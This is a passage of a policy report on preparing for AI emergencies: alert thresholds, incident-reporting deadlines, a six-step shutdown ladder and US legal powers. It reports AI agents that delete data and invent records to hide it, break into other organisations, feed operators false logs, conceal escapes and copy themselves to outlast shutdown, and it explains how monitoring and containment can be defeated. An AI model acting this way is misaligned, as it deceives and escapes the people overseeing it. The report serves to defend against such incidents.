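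Tkeshelashvili and colleagues counted three indicators even in the coding assistant that wiped a company's database in 2025. The assistant also tried to hide the deletion by inventing more than 4,000 user records. Few people would call that incident one step short of an emergency. The scheme is unclear about whether one feature of a level is enough or all of them must be present, so two careful duty officers could classify the same evidence as Level 2 or Level 4.

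The scheme also doesn't set a response for each level. IST concluded from Level 2 that policymakers and developers should pay attention and ask questions, which is sensible advice but not much more specific than an "orange" alert. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the danger may come by a route nobody has listed, and that the systems may already be in use everywhere by Level 4. For now, the scheme is more useful for deciding what to monitor than for deciding when to activate a plan.

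The three degrees of loss of control defined by Stix and colleagues at Apollo come closer to what a responder needs to know, because they measure how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. But when an event begins, nobody can know whether it will pass their $1.4 billion threshold. A plan that used the scale would therefore have to rely on a forecast, and should specify who makes it. Somani and colleagues at RAND recommend that governments and developers first agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that developers then write escalation rules and practise them.

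A short list of events that always count may be easier to apply than a scale. WHO has one for disease, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox or SARS. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equivalent for AI with three entries: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; theft of a model's weights; and loss of control by the developer. Any of these would go straight to international coordination, before anyone had confirmed harm. The paper argues for this because there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the damage. If someone steals a model's weights, for instance, the developer may notice the theft but not see what the thief does next.

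Gomez and colleagues tested their full set of criteria on ten incidents. Five reached the highest alert level, two triggered a lower alert, and three triggered no alert, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a case in which somebody had failed to pass on a credible warning. Because the researchers chose the incidents and applied the rules themselves, the trial shows where the rules work poorly but not whether a tired official would apply them the same way.

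### What developers have to report, and how fast

Governments can start their own plans only if they hear about an incident. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three define the term identically. Three of the four kinds of incident in the definition require actual harm, so the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

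The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
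| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

The European rules suit an emergency better because they set shorter deadlines for events that are likely to spread. They also cover some breaches that haven't hurt anyone yet. A 15-day deadline helps a government learn from an incident but is far too long to help stop one. A Californian report also need not contain much. The law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally.

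California law did not require anyone to report the break-in at Hugging Face. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing of state legislators that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The incidents that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed also fell outside the law. Arnold and Llerena had been more cautious in July. They thought the agents might have met the tests for deception, but that it would be hard to show materially increased catastrophic risk from an attack that caused little financial damage and no injuries.

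They think the law has a deeper fault, which is that a developer must establish deception and catastrophic risk before it reports, even though officials need the report to judge both. The Office of Emergency Services replied that the law was never meant to cover every security breach that involves an AI company. If it did, officials could receive more reports than they could handle. But July's events were hardly routine, and OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

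Nobody outside the state government can easily tell whether developers have reported anything else. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first annual summary, which will omit companies' names, is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to carry out the law, listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as a task California had yet to finish.

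A precise threshold can still be too high. One of SB 53's tests is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage, and Gomez and colleagues object that a breach affecting 10,000 people could fall below both figures. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, counts infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights, which an engineer cannot test for by looking at a log. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's rules for banks, which use several modest thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours, and require firms to add up related incidents with the same cause.

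Near misses should be reported too, because they can reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, counts events that "did or could have caused harm". The law should require a brief notice of any such event within a day or two, and a full report later. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending the brief notice first when a long report would distract staff from containing the damage. Laws that let officials order a shutdown need a stricter definition of an emergency, because a mistaken shutdown does far more harm than an unnecessary notice.

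### Why alarms go unheeded, or never sound

The obvious objection to a low threshold is that it causes false alarms. IST reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. An alarm as accurate as the one in the worked example would have caught about five of the six, but it would also have flagged some 1,400 harmless runs. More than 99 in 100 alarms would be false, and staff investigating them all would probably stop looking carefully well before the end. A second check that works differently from the first can remove most of the false alarms. Two monitors that read the same log are not much better than one, because the same quirk can cause the same error in both.

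Some harms are so common that an alarm set off by any single case would never stop. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show signs of risk such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate of such harms, as banks do with fraud.

A developer may also choose not to look for incidents. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never checks has nothing to report. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, but the company found it only when it searched its records after OpenAI's embarrassment. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger a duty to report, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, companies have a reason to do it badly or skip it. They recommend setting minimum requirements and letting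 companies submit some reports anonymously. Wasil and colleagues would go further and station government auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Inspectors would cost more and might grow too friendly with the companies, but they would not depend on a company's willingness to search for incidents.

The hardest case is an AI system that hides the evidence. Suppose agents learn to conceal their escapes, so that the alarm in the worked example catches only 20 per cent of them. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real escape is still about 2 per cent, enough for a pause. The larger change is that a night without an alarm now gives almost no reassurance. It used to cut the chance of an escape from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000, but now it cuts it only to roughly 1 in 1,200.

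Planners should therefore include indicators that an agent would find hard to falsify, such as a cloud provider's bill, network records kept on separate machines, and complaints from outsiders. They can also make missing evidence a trigger, just as railway engineers design signals to show red when the power fails. For example, a developer can set its tests to pause whenever a monitor stops sending data or a log has an unexplained gap, and to resume only after a person finds out why.

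## Which responses should be ready, from mildest to most drastic?

An alarm is useful only if people can respond in proportion to it. If planners have prepared only a drastic response, the staff on duty must either use it on weak evidence or wait for better evidence, which may come too late. Europe's armies had plans like this in 1914, and the United States had one for nuclear war in 1961.

### Two all-or-nothing war plans

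In 1914, armies moved by rail on timetables that took years to prepare. On 29 July, Tsar Nicholas II approved a general mobilisation, changed it that evening to a partial one against Austria-Hungary, and went back to the general one the next day. His generals had no workable plan for a partial mobilisation, and they warned that starting one would disrupt a general mobilisation if Russia needed it later.

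In 1914, Germany's only up-to-date plan for a war with Russia began with an attack on France. On 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and he asked to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, replied that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The year before, his staff had stopped updating their plan for an eastern deployment.

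Historians disagree about how much this mattered. A. J. P. Taylor, in *War by Time-Table* (1969), blamed the mobilisation plans for turning a crisis into a general war. Marc Trachtenberg, in *History and Strategy* (1991), argued that the leaders knew what mobilisation meant and accepted the risk. Moltke may also have been wrong that the armies could not be redirected, because the head of the army's railway division later published a detailed scheme for turning most of them east within two weeks. Still, when the kaiser asked for a different option at the critical moment, his staff had not prepared one.

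The first American plan to coordinate all the country's nuclear forces, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. Given enough warning, the United States would have sent more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe, even if China had stayed out of the war. The plan listed 14 options, but they differed mainly in how much time the forces had to prepare. By 1962, the Kennedy administration had a revised plan that let a president hold back attacks on cities or particular countries. In 1974, President Nixon signed a directive calling for much smaller strikes.

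Scholars still argue about how real these choices were, since even the smaller attacks in the 1962 plan were enormous. They also argue about whether it was wise to offer them, because a president with a small option might be more willing to start a nuclear war. The historian Campbell Craig thinks Eisenhower avoided limited options on purpose, so that his advisers would always prefer to compromise.

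Craig's argument is weak when applied to AI emergencies. A terrifying plan may make a rival government cautious, but it does nothing about a software fault. The Russian generals' complaint is more relevant, because a mild response can do harm if it disrupts a stronger one that may be needed later.

### The six steps

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), written at Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, sets out a response ladder for an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. The paper describes who would act at each step and how that step might fail, and focuses mainly on the last step, cutting the electricity. The preparations and costs in the table follow from what each step would switch off and are not taken from the paper.

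| Step | Who acts | What must be ready | Cost to others | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | Monitors on every agent; logs that agents cannot alter | Very small | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Revoking credentials and cutting connections voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | A full list of the agent's accounts and passwords | The agent's own work stops | The agent has credentials nobody knows about |
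| 3. Model shutdown | Developer | A full list of running copies; warnings and fallbacks for customers | Every customer loses the model | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Facility shutdown | Data-centre operator | A contact at any hour; a way to verify the request | Other customers in the building may lose service | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
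| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Network providers, internet exchanges, the building's operator | A list of every connection and who runs it | Everyone who relies on those connections | One missed connection keeps the agent online |
| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | A safe way to disconnect; a plan for the site's generators | Everyone in the building, and perhaps others on the grid | Backup power, or machines in another country |

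Even monitoring, the first step, is unreliable. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and only eight were caught every time. The results come from a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

The ladder also jumps from revoking one agent's passwords, which affects one customer, to shutting down a model, which affects all of them. A developer can fill this gap with narrower controls. For example, it could remove the model's internet access, stop opening new accounts, or suspend only customers who run agents overnight. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, according to Axios. Anthropic lacked such fine control in June 2026 and had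 to withdraw two models from everyone.

Another possible step is to disable a group of AI chips without relying on the building's operator. Officials could do this if the chips stopped working without a valid licence, as the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024. But Axios notes that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against attackers, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

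The order of the steps depends partly on whether the operator cooperates. A willing operator can disconnect a few servers from the network, which does less harm than switching off the building and preserves evidence in the machines' memory. Colgan and colleagues put network disconnection fifth because they mean disconnection by outsiders when the operator has not acted. A plan should therefore list the cooperative version of each measure separately, well before the forced one.

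### An agent on rented servers

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an invented agent. A mid-sized firm licenses a model from a developer that does not publish its weights, and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the agent on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, which houses many companies' machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees.

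Monitoring fails because the agent gives the firm false logs. Revoking the agent's credentials fails because it has created more under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list. The developer cannot shut the model down because the licence gave it no control over the retrained agent or the servers.

The data centre's operator decides next, and could switch off the rented servers in minutes. But the customer is paying its bills, its logs look normal, and it may sue if the request turns out to be a mistake. Officials could seek a court order, but Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) warns that the agent might copy itself elsewhere before they get one. If officials ask the network providers to disconnect the building instead, officials have to find every connection into it, and cutting them all would take the other tenants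 offline. If officials ask the utility to cut the power, the building's generators will probably start.

Every early step fails in this example, so it shows what could happen, not what usually would. Much of the trouble comes from what two contracts left out. The developer could have licensed its model only with a remote way to disable it, and the data centre's rental terms could have allowed the operator to isolate a customer's servers after a verified warning. Both clauses would cost little to add beforehand. The agent might get round the first by removing the control from its own copy, but the second would be harder to evade because someone outside the firm would carry it out by hand.

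An AI that works against its operators also makes several steps likely to fail together. Suppose each of the first five steps has a 30 per cent chance of failing, for unrelated reasons. All five would then fail in only about 1 in 400 emergencies. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that one cause defeats all five, such as false logs that hide the problem from everyone, the chance of total failure rises to about 1 in 19. Colgan and colleagues argue that a hostile system would try to cause all the failures at once, by deceiving or threatening the people who could order a shutdown, or by taking over the computers that would carry it out. At least one step should therefore rely on different people and records from the others, and on a switch that no software controls.

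### Why cutting the power is a weak last resort

Suddenly cutting the power to data centres could fail to stop the computers, because they have backup generators and batteries, and could still endanger the neighbours' electricity supply. In July 2024, 60 data centres in northern Virginia left the grid at the same moment and switched to their own generators after a standard safety mechanism reacted to a change in voltage. C3 News Mag's *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* reports that this left a huge surplus of electricity on the grid and alarmed power company officials.

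US energy policy treats this backup power as an advantage. During the heatwaves of 2026, the Energy Department let grid operators direct large users, including data centres, to run on their own generators, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. Some new sites will hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) describes 12 projects with on-site power as their main supply and a combined announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. Not all of these will be built soon, but the arrangement can be robust. When the gas turbines at one small site in Virginia failed for 24 hours, it kept running on diesel generators.

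For this step to work, a government would also have to stop the generators, by sending someone to the site or cutting off the fuel. Either way, it would need the cooperation of the building's staff or physical control of the building, and with either of those it could switch off the servers instead.

A more serious limit is that cutting the power to one building achieves little if a second copy of the model is running in another, perhaps abroad. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a copy are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could have trained the model.

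A shutdown works only if people can detect the escape, decide what to do and carry out the order before the agent has established itself somewhere else. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An agent could send that over a connection of 10 gigabits per second in about 13 minutes, whereas OpenAI took more than five and a half hours after its alert on 19 July to issue its first stop orders. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, the same transfer would take 22 hours. Such a limit has few drawbacks and gives the other steps time to work.

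The limit does not help against an agent that can do without its original weights. It might continue with an open-weight model already available elsewhere, and would then need to send only its instructions, notes and stolen passwords, which takes seconds. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to stop a system that can move faster than people can find it and issue an order. They think the measure is most useful against a moderately dangerous system on known machines, when no developer can stop the software. This set of cases is fairly narrow, because the agent must be harmful enough to justify cutting a building's power but unable to leave the building, and the operator must have refused to act.

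### Two other ways to arrange the responses

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers fix the fault if they can, restrict or suspend the model for the public and their own staff, and report to the authorities. Companies that rent out computing power could cut off the hardware an escaping AI needs to spread. Developers could also call in outside experts they had vetted beforehand. As a small precedent, Zhang and colleagues cite Google's February 2024 decision to pause Gemini's generation of images of people. Their paper is a revised version of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

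These measures roughly match Colgan and colleagues' first four steps. Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes, and they do not discuss what to do if a cloud company refuses to act. But their list includes internal access, which is easy to forget. A model withdrawn from customers can still do harm inside the developer, as OpenAI's did in July.

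Gruetzemacher focuses on the more drastic end and sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 covers local measures, up to the disruption of one data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down several computing clusters or parts of a network. Class 2 is a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure such as electricity, which he would reserve for an imminent threat that humanity will lose power over its own future. Cutting the power to one building, the top of the Brown ladder, falls in Class 0. Gruetzemacher also doubts that a crisis would ever require switching off just two or three data centres. If switching off one is not enough, he expects that the AI will have spread widely and that stopping it will take a much larger response.

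He suggests starting each class of measures when the damage from the AI is roughly as large as the damage the measures would do. This keeps the response in proportion, but it could make people wait too long. Suppose an incident has done $1 billion of damage, the damage doubles every day, and a network shutdown that would end it costs $8 billion. Acting today would bring the total loss to $9 billion. Waiting three days, until the damage has reached $8 billion, would bring it to $16 billion. Planners should compare the damage a measure would do with the further damage it is likely to prevent, not with the damage so far.

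The best part of Gruetzemacher's framework covers how to lift emergency measures safely. Containing an AI stops it from doing more harm, but copies may survive, and restoring the network would let them start again. He imagines an agent that hides its weights across many household devices, along with a small program that reads the news and restarts the agent once the authorities relax their measures. This scenario is speculative, but a simpler version of the problem occurred in July, when OpenAI rebuilt its package server, resumed the tests and had agents back on the internet within 47 hours. Each response therefore needs a condition for ending it. Gruetzemacher would restart systems in a limited "safe mode" and keep them there until engineers have checked them.

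### Options that would reach the whole world

If an AI had copied itself across many countries, the steps above might all be too local. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme options. He chose them because the United States could conceivably carry them out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

- Nuclear explosions high above the Earth would produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Nobody can predict how much computing equipment would fail, because buildings shield what is inside them. The explosions could ruin electricity networks that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might take them for the start of a war.
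- A shutdown of the global internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate. The internet has so many alternative routes that some traffic would probably continue. Banks, emergency services and industrial controls would suffer badly, and people would have to fight the AI without the internet themselves.
- Specialised AI tools could hunt down the copies or use up the computing power they need. This would be more precise, but the tools do not exist yet, might not work against a capable opponent, and could themselves get out of control.

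Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that countries should coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the paper for RAND, thinks hunting tools would be more useful for removing an AI that people had already contained. Neither has tested any of these options, and nobody could safely test the first two at full scale.

None of the three should be a ready step in an ordinary plan. A government might still study them in advance, so that if a frightened leader considers one during a crisis, an adviser can explain why it would probably fail. Vermeer thinks milder measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, would probably be better when officials know where an AI is running.

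### When hospitals and banks lose the model

Much milder steps can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the emergency. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights, although CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours. Taking a widely used AI model offline could have similar effects.

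The harm from losing a model depends on what the model does. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) contrast a bank, where a failed model might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, with a water utility, where it might leave the pipes dry. They report that AI is becoming essential to running the US electricity grid, transport and communications. AI depends on the same electricity and communications, so switching off a model that helps to run the grid could make it harder to restore power to the data centres.

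Different users need different fallbacks. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent scans from routine ones needs enough doctors on call to read all the scans in the order they arrive, and a simple rule for picking out emergencies. A bank could fall back on older software that holds any unusually large payment, though this would delay some honest customers. A software company can usually wait a day, but it needs a record of what its agents were doing so staff can finish or undo work that stopped halfway.

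Another developer's model is the easiest fallback to buy, but that developer may not have enough capacity if thousands of customers switch in the same hour, and both models may run in the same data centre. An older version of the withdrawn model is even riskier because it may have the same fault. In July, OpenAI had to shut down a whole family of related models.

Manual fallbacks decay if nobody uses them. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace human workers gradually, which will leave fewer people able to step in. A hospital that has cut its night staff because an AI model sorts the scans may still have a written manual procedure but nobody to carry it out. It could check by switching the model off for an hour on a quiet day.

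Developers may not know who would be hurt if they withdrew a model, because many customers reach it through another company's product. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* points out that the United States does not formally class AI as critical infrastructure, so it has no shared record of which important services rely on it. Developers could ask customers to register uses that affect safety, and warn those customers first. They might also keep a hospital connected to a restricted version of the model, without internet access or other tools, while withdrawing the full version. The exemption must not depend on the customer's name alone, because in the Brown example the agent had already broken into hospitals.

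Good fallbacks also make it easier to justify a shutdown. In the previous section's invented figures, withdrawing a model for a day cost $30 million and was worth doing only if the chance of a real emergency was above 15 per cent. If customers' fallbacks reduced the cost to $10 million, the threshold would fall to 5 per cent, and the first alarm, which had an 8.3 per cent chance of being real, would justify withdrawing the model. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order drastic measures if they know that society can survive them. Spending on fallbacks could bring repeated benefits if, as Jackson (2026) suggests in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, damaging AI incidents become a lasting feature of life.

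### Does a ladder waste time?

A ladder of responses could be dangerous if responders wait for each step to fail before starting the next. Suppose it takes 10 minutes to revoke an agent's passwords, one hour to get the developer to shut down the model, two hours to reach and persuade the data centre's operator, and six hours to disconnect the building from outside. Taken one at a time, these steps would leave the building online for more than nine hours. In July, agents at Hugging Face took only 26 minutes to go from first stealing information to sharing working credentials.

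Responders can save some of this time by making all the calls at once. The building is then offline after six hours, and they can cancel the later steps if an early one works. Most of the work in a drastic step is finding people, checking identities and preparing orders, which harms nobody if the step proves unnecessary. In the same way, the kaiser's staff could have kept the eastern plan up to date, even though he could not have moved his army east in an afternoon.

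Staff can also skip steps. A plan can specify where to start for each kind of emergency, so that staff don't spend an hour closing customer accounts when a model's weights are already running on a stranger's servers. Frightened people may skip too far, so a plan could let staff jump freely among steps they can undo within a day and require a senior person's approval for more drastic ones.

The objection is stronger when the AI is hostile, because a mild step may warn it. Security teams often watch an intruder quietly until they can shut every entrance at once, since an intruder who loses one password may use another or start destroying records. Similarly, revoking an agent's passwords while its network connection is open could prompt it to copy itself elsewhere. As with the Russian generals, the partial measure would make the full one harder. One solution is to cut the network connection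 first, even though this is more disruptive, because the agent then can't react to later steps. Waiting until everything is ready would be worse if the agent is already doing serious harm.

Taking reversible steps first usually resolves the conflict between speed and caution, because people can act before they are sure and undo the step if they were wrong. But even a reversible step can do permanent harm. If an operator disconnects a hospital's systems for an hour, a patient may die before they are reconnected. Other steps look harmless but cannot be undone, such as wiping a server that holds the only record of where an agent sent its copies. Staff should isolate such a server first, and erase it only after investigators have copied its disks and memory.

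## Who may order a shutdown, and under what law?

A developer can switch off its own model without permission. The law matters when the company refuses, cannot be reached, or no longer controls the copy doing the damage. It also matters when a data-centre operator is willing to help but fears the customer will sue. Officials who have had to look for legal powers during a crisis have had mixed results.

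### Lehman Brothers and the "break the glass" memo

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and panic spread through the world's financial markets. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, later said they had lacked the legal authority to save it. The Federal Reserve could lend to almost any company in "unusual and exigent circumstances", but only against adequate collateral, and the two men said Lehman did not have enough.

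The economist Laurence Ball disputes this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018). He went through Lehman's accounts and concluded that it had enough collateral for the loan it needed. He also found no sign that officials had seriously examined the legal question at the time, and thinks they feared the political reaction to another bailout. A day after the bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve used the same power to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Bernanke replies that AIG, unlike Lehman, had sound businesses to pledge.

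Both accounts should worry people who plan for AI emergencies. Bernanke's implies that officials lacked the power when they needed it, while Ball's implies that the power was vague enough for them to say afterwards that they never had it.

The Treasury was better prepared for what came next. In April 2008, two of its officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, had written a "break the glass" memo on how the government could buy $500 billion of mortgage assets from banks. The memo also listed alternatives, such as buying shares in the banks. The Treasury did not ask Congress for the power to make such purchases then, because it expected Congress to refuse until a disaster was under way.

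On 20 September, the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion in a proposal of about three pages, which would have stopped any court from reviewing how the Treasury spent the money. The House of Representatives rejected a much fuller version on 29 September, share prices plunged, and President George W. Bush signed a revised one on 3 October. Congress had added court review, a special inspector general and an oversight panel.

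How much the memo helped is debatable. It gave officials a head start on a plan to buy mortgage assets, but on 14 October they announced they would put $250 billion directly into banks. The new law allowed this because it let the Treasury buy any financial instrument it judged necessary for stability. In December, the Treasury used the same fund to lend to carmakers. Supporters saw this as useful flexibility, while critics complained that Congress had approved one programme and got another.

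### The bill that Britain had drafted in advance

British officials went further than the Treasury and drafted the law itself. After a pandemic exercise in 2016, they worked on a Pandemic Influenza Bill that ministers could put to Parliament if a severe flu arrived. In March 2020 they turned it into the Coronavirus Bill, which ran to more than 300 pages, too many to write from scratch in the time available. Ministers introduced it on 19 March, the House of Commons passed it in a single day, and it became law on 25 March.

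Members of Parliament could hardly read 300 pages in that time either. The government had kept its draft private, though it could have published it years earlier and let Parliament debate it calmly.

The draft also kept the flu plan's assumptions. Much of it dealt with keeping services going while staff were ill, for example by registering retired doctors and simplifying the paperwork for deaths. The lockdown in England rested mainly on a different law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Jonathan Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, argued that the 1984 act did not allow a lockdown. The Court of Appeal did not rule that it did until December 2020, eight months after the lockdown began.

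Police officers also struggled with the new powers, even though the law had been drafted early. In May 2020, the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 charges under the Coronavirus Act and found that all of them were wrong.

Most of the act's temporary powers expired after two years, and the Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them.

### What US officials could use today

The US has no law written for stopping an AI system. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 legal memo, examined existing laws that the government could use to track and license advanced AI, and concluded that they would not support a complete system. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise found that no federal agency has the authority to license models. A single emergency order needs less legal authority than a licensing system, but most of the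 available powers are still poorly suited to issuing one.

| Power | What it allows | Why it might not stop an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The Commerce Department can require a licence at once, by letter | They concern foreign access, and generally do not cover software that anyone can download |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president can block dealings that involve a foreign country or person | The threat must come at least substantially from abroad |
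| Communications Act | The president can close certain radio devices in a national emergency, and wire networks in war or under threat of war | Courts might not accept that a data centre is a radio device |
| Defense Production Act | The president can put government contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities | Presidents have used it to increase production, not to stop it |
| Federal Power Act | The Energy Department can order temporary connections and generation, and can protect the grid from attack | Congress wrote it to keep the power on |
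| Court order | A judge can order a company to act, or let officers seize a machine | It takes evidence, a named target and time |

The emergency economic powers are weakest in the most likely case, in which an American company's model runs in an American data centre and harms Americans. They also exempt "informational materials", and LawAI thinks it is unclear whether that includes a model's weights.

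The emergency power in the Communications Act of 1934 covers devices that emit radio waves within a certain range and could serve as a navigational aid more than five miles away. LawAI thinks a court could conceivably read this to include computers and data centres, but notes that no president has ever used the power. In May 2026, Lawfare, a website on national-security law, rejected both this act and the economic powers as a basis for a federal system of reviewing AI models, because courts would probably not accept such stretched readings. Judges might be more lenient in a real emergency, but an official who needs a data centre shut down urgently must have an order that the operator's lawyer will recognise as valid.

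The Defense Production Act looks more promising because, as the Mercatus Center at George Mason University points out, its definition of "national defense" includes homeland security and emergency preparedness. In theory, the government could order a cloud company to use its machines for something else. But no president has used the power to allocate facilities since the Cold War, and during Covid the government used the act to get more masks and ventilators. The act also lapses unless Congress renews it.

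One neglected part of the act could help before an emergency. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence, with the president's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for carrying them out. Rival developers could use it to agree that if one of them warns of a dangerous agent, the others will block the agent's accounts.

### Why officials could not lawfully cut the power in time

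Electricity law is meant to keep power flowing, not to shut it off. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Department can order "temporary" connections of power plants and lines in an emergency. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes how the department used this section in 2025 to keep the Campbell coal plant in Michigan running, although regulators had decided that the grid did not need it. A newer section lets the department issue orders to protect the grid if the president declares a grid security emergency. Such orders might help if an AI attacked power stations, but not if it was stealing from hospitals.

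States have some powers of their own. According to the Compute Law Blog, a Texas law requires sites that draw more than 75 megawatts to cut their use during grid emergencies. This law might not apply in an AI emergency, because an AI could cause great harm without causing an electricity shortage, and it could run at a much smaller site.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that under current law, neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly cut the electricity to an escaped AI. They describe the legal powers to disconnect a building from the internet as ill-suited, untested or both. They see the courts as the realistic route if the companies involved will not act. They accept that officials might disregard the legal obstacles if an AI threatened civilisation, but worry that for a moderately dangerous system, officials would probably obey the law and lose time.

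Courts can act quickly. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order can last 14 days. Judges can also approve search warrants by telephone. In April 2011, a federal court in Connecticut let the Justice Department take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and send the infected machines a command to stop the malware.

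But the investigators in the Coreflood case knew which servers they wanted and had time to prepare their evidence. In an AI emergency, government lawyers might have to find the right building, explain to a judge why the customer's normal-looking logs are false, and decide whom to name as the defendant. They could do much of this work beforehand by drafting template applications for court orders and agreeing on which court will have a judge on call.

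### The order that took two models offline

The government has already used one of these powers against AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours because it could not sort its users by nationality. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to a model.

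The government did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it probably relied on a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. He finds the legal framework plausible but doubts that it extends to hosted models. Users of a hosted model never receive its weights, and export law has not traditionally treated foreigners' use of American online software as an export. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to change this, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such use.

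The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other companies' models could also find. The department lifted the controls later in June, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

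The order shows that a government can take a model offline very quickly if the company obeys. It also shows how much damage a poorly targeted order can do. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that the order hurt people who were using the models to defend against cyberattacks. Allied governments also lost access. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

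### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

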